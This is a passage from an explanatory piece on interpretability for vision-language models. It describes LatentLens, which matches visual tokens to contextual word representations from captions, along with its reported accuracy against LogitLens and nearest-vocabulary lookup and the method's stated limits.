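The labels still depend on the sentences in the pool. ChatGPT wrote the first batch, and the researchers asked it for more descriptions of certain kinds, such as colours, after seeing patterns in the results. Some heads had no clear role, and Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge that the pool may have lacked the right descriptions. The method also leaves out indirect effects, where one layer changes what a later layer does.

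LatentLens is for vision-language models that answer in words. In these models, an image encoder turns each patch of a picture into a vector, and a small network converts that vector into a form that a language model can process alongside text. Krojer and colleagues call the converted vectors visual tokens. The obvious way to interpret a visual token is to look up the nearest word in the language model's vocabulary, as Zhou and colleagues did with CoOp's learned vectors.

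Krojer and colleagues compared visual tokens with words in context instead. They ran about 3 million captions through the language model and stored the vectors it computed for the words at eight layers. They then found the five nearest stored vectors for each visual token. A patch showing part of a tower might match "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks".

In a test on 15 models, GPT-5 judged whether at least one of the five words fitted the marked part of the picture. On average, at least one did in 68% of cases with LatentLens, 32% with the nearest vocabulary words and 24% with LogitLens, which converts a vector into the model's prediction for the next word. For a patch with the word "couch" written on it, LogitLens returned "potato", a word that often follows "couch", instead of the word in the picture.

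The gap between 32% and 68% is a reason to be cautious about calling a model's internal states unreadable, because the visual tokens were the same in each case and only the set of reference vectors changed. The visual tokens entering the language model also tended to match its middle-layer representations of words in context better than its raw vocabulary entries. Similarly, some of the gibberish in optimised prompts may come from forcing a rich embedding into a few separate tokens.

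The 68% is also based on a generous definition, since the judge accepted a word if it was conceptually related to the patch or described something elsewhere in the picture. People agreed substantially with the judge (a Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 1 is complete agreement). The share of readable tokens varied between models, from 33–35% on average for two large ones to 86% for a version of Molmo.

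LatentLens can only return words from its captions. In a test on three models, using only 1% of the captions lowered the share of readable tokens just from 72% to 67%, but the descriptions became less precise. Krojer and colleagues warn that the choice of captions may influence the judgements. More seriously, they did not test whether the words they found affect the model's answers. Soft prompts can be close to almost any text and still make a model perform an unrelated task, so a visual token close to "clocks" need not make the model behave as if it had processed that word. To find out, a researcher would have to alter the visual token and check whether the model still mentions a clock.
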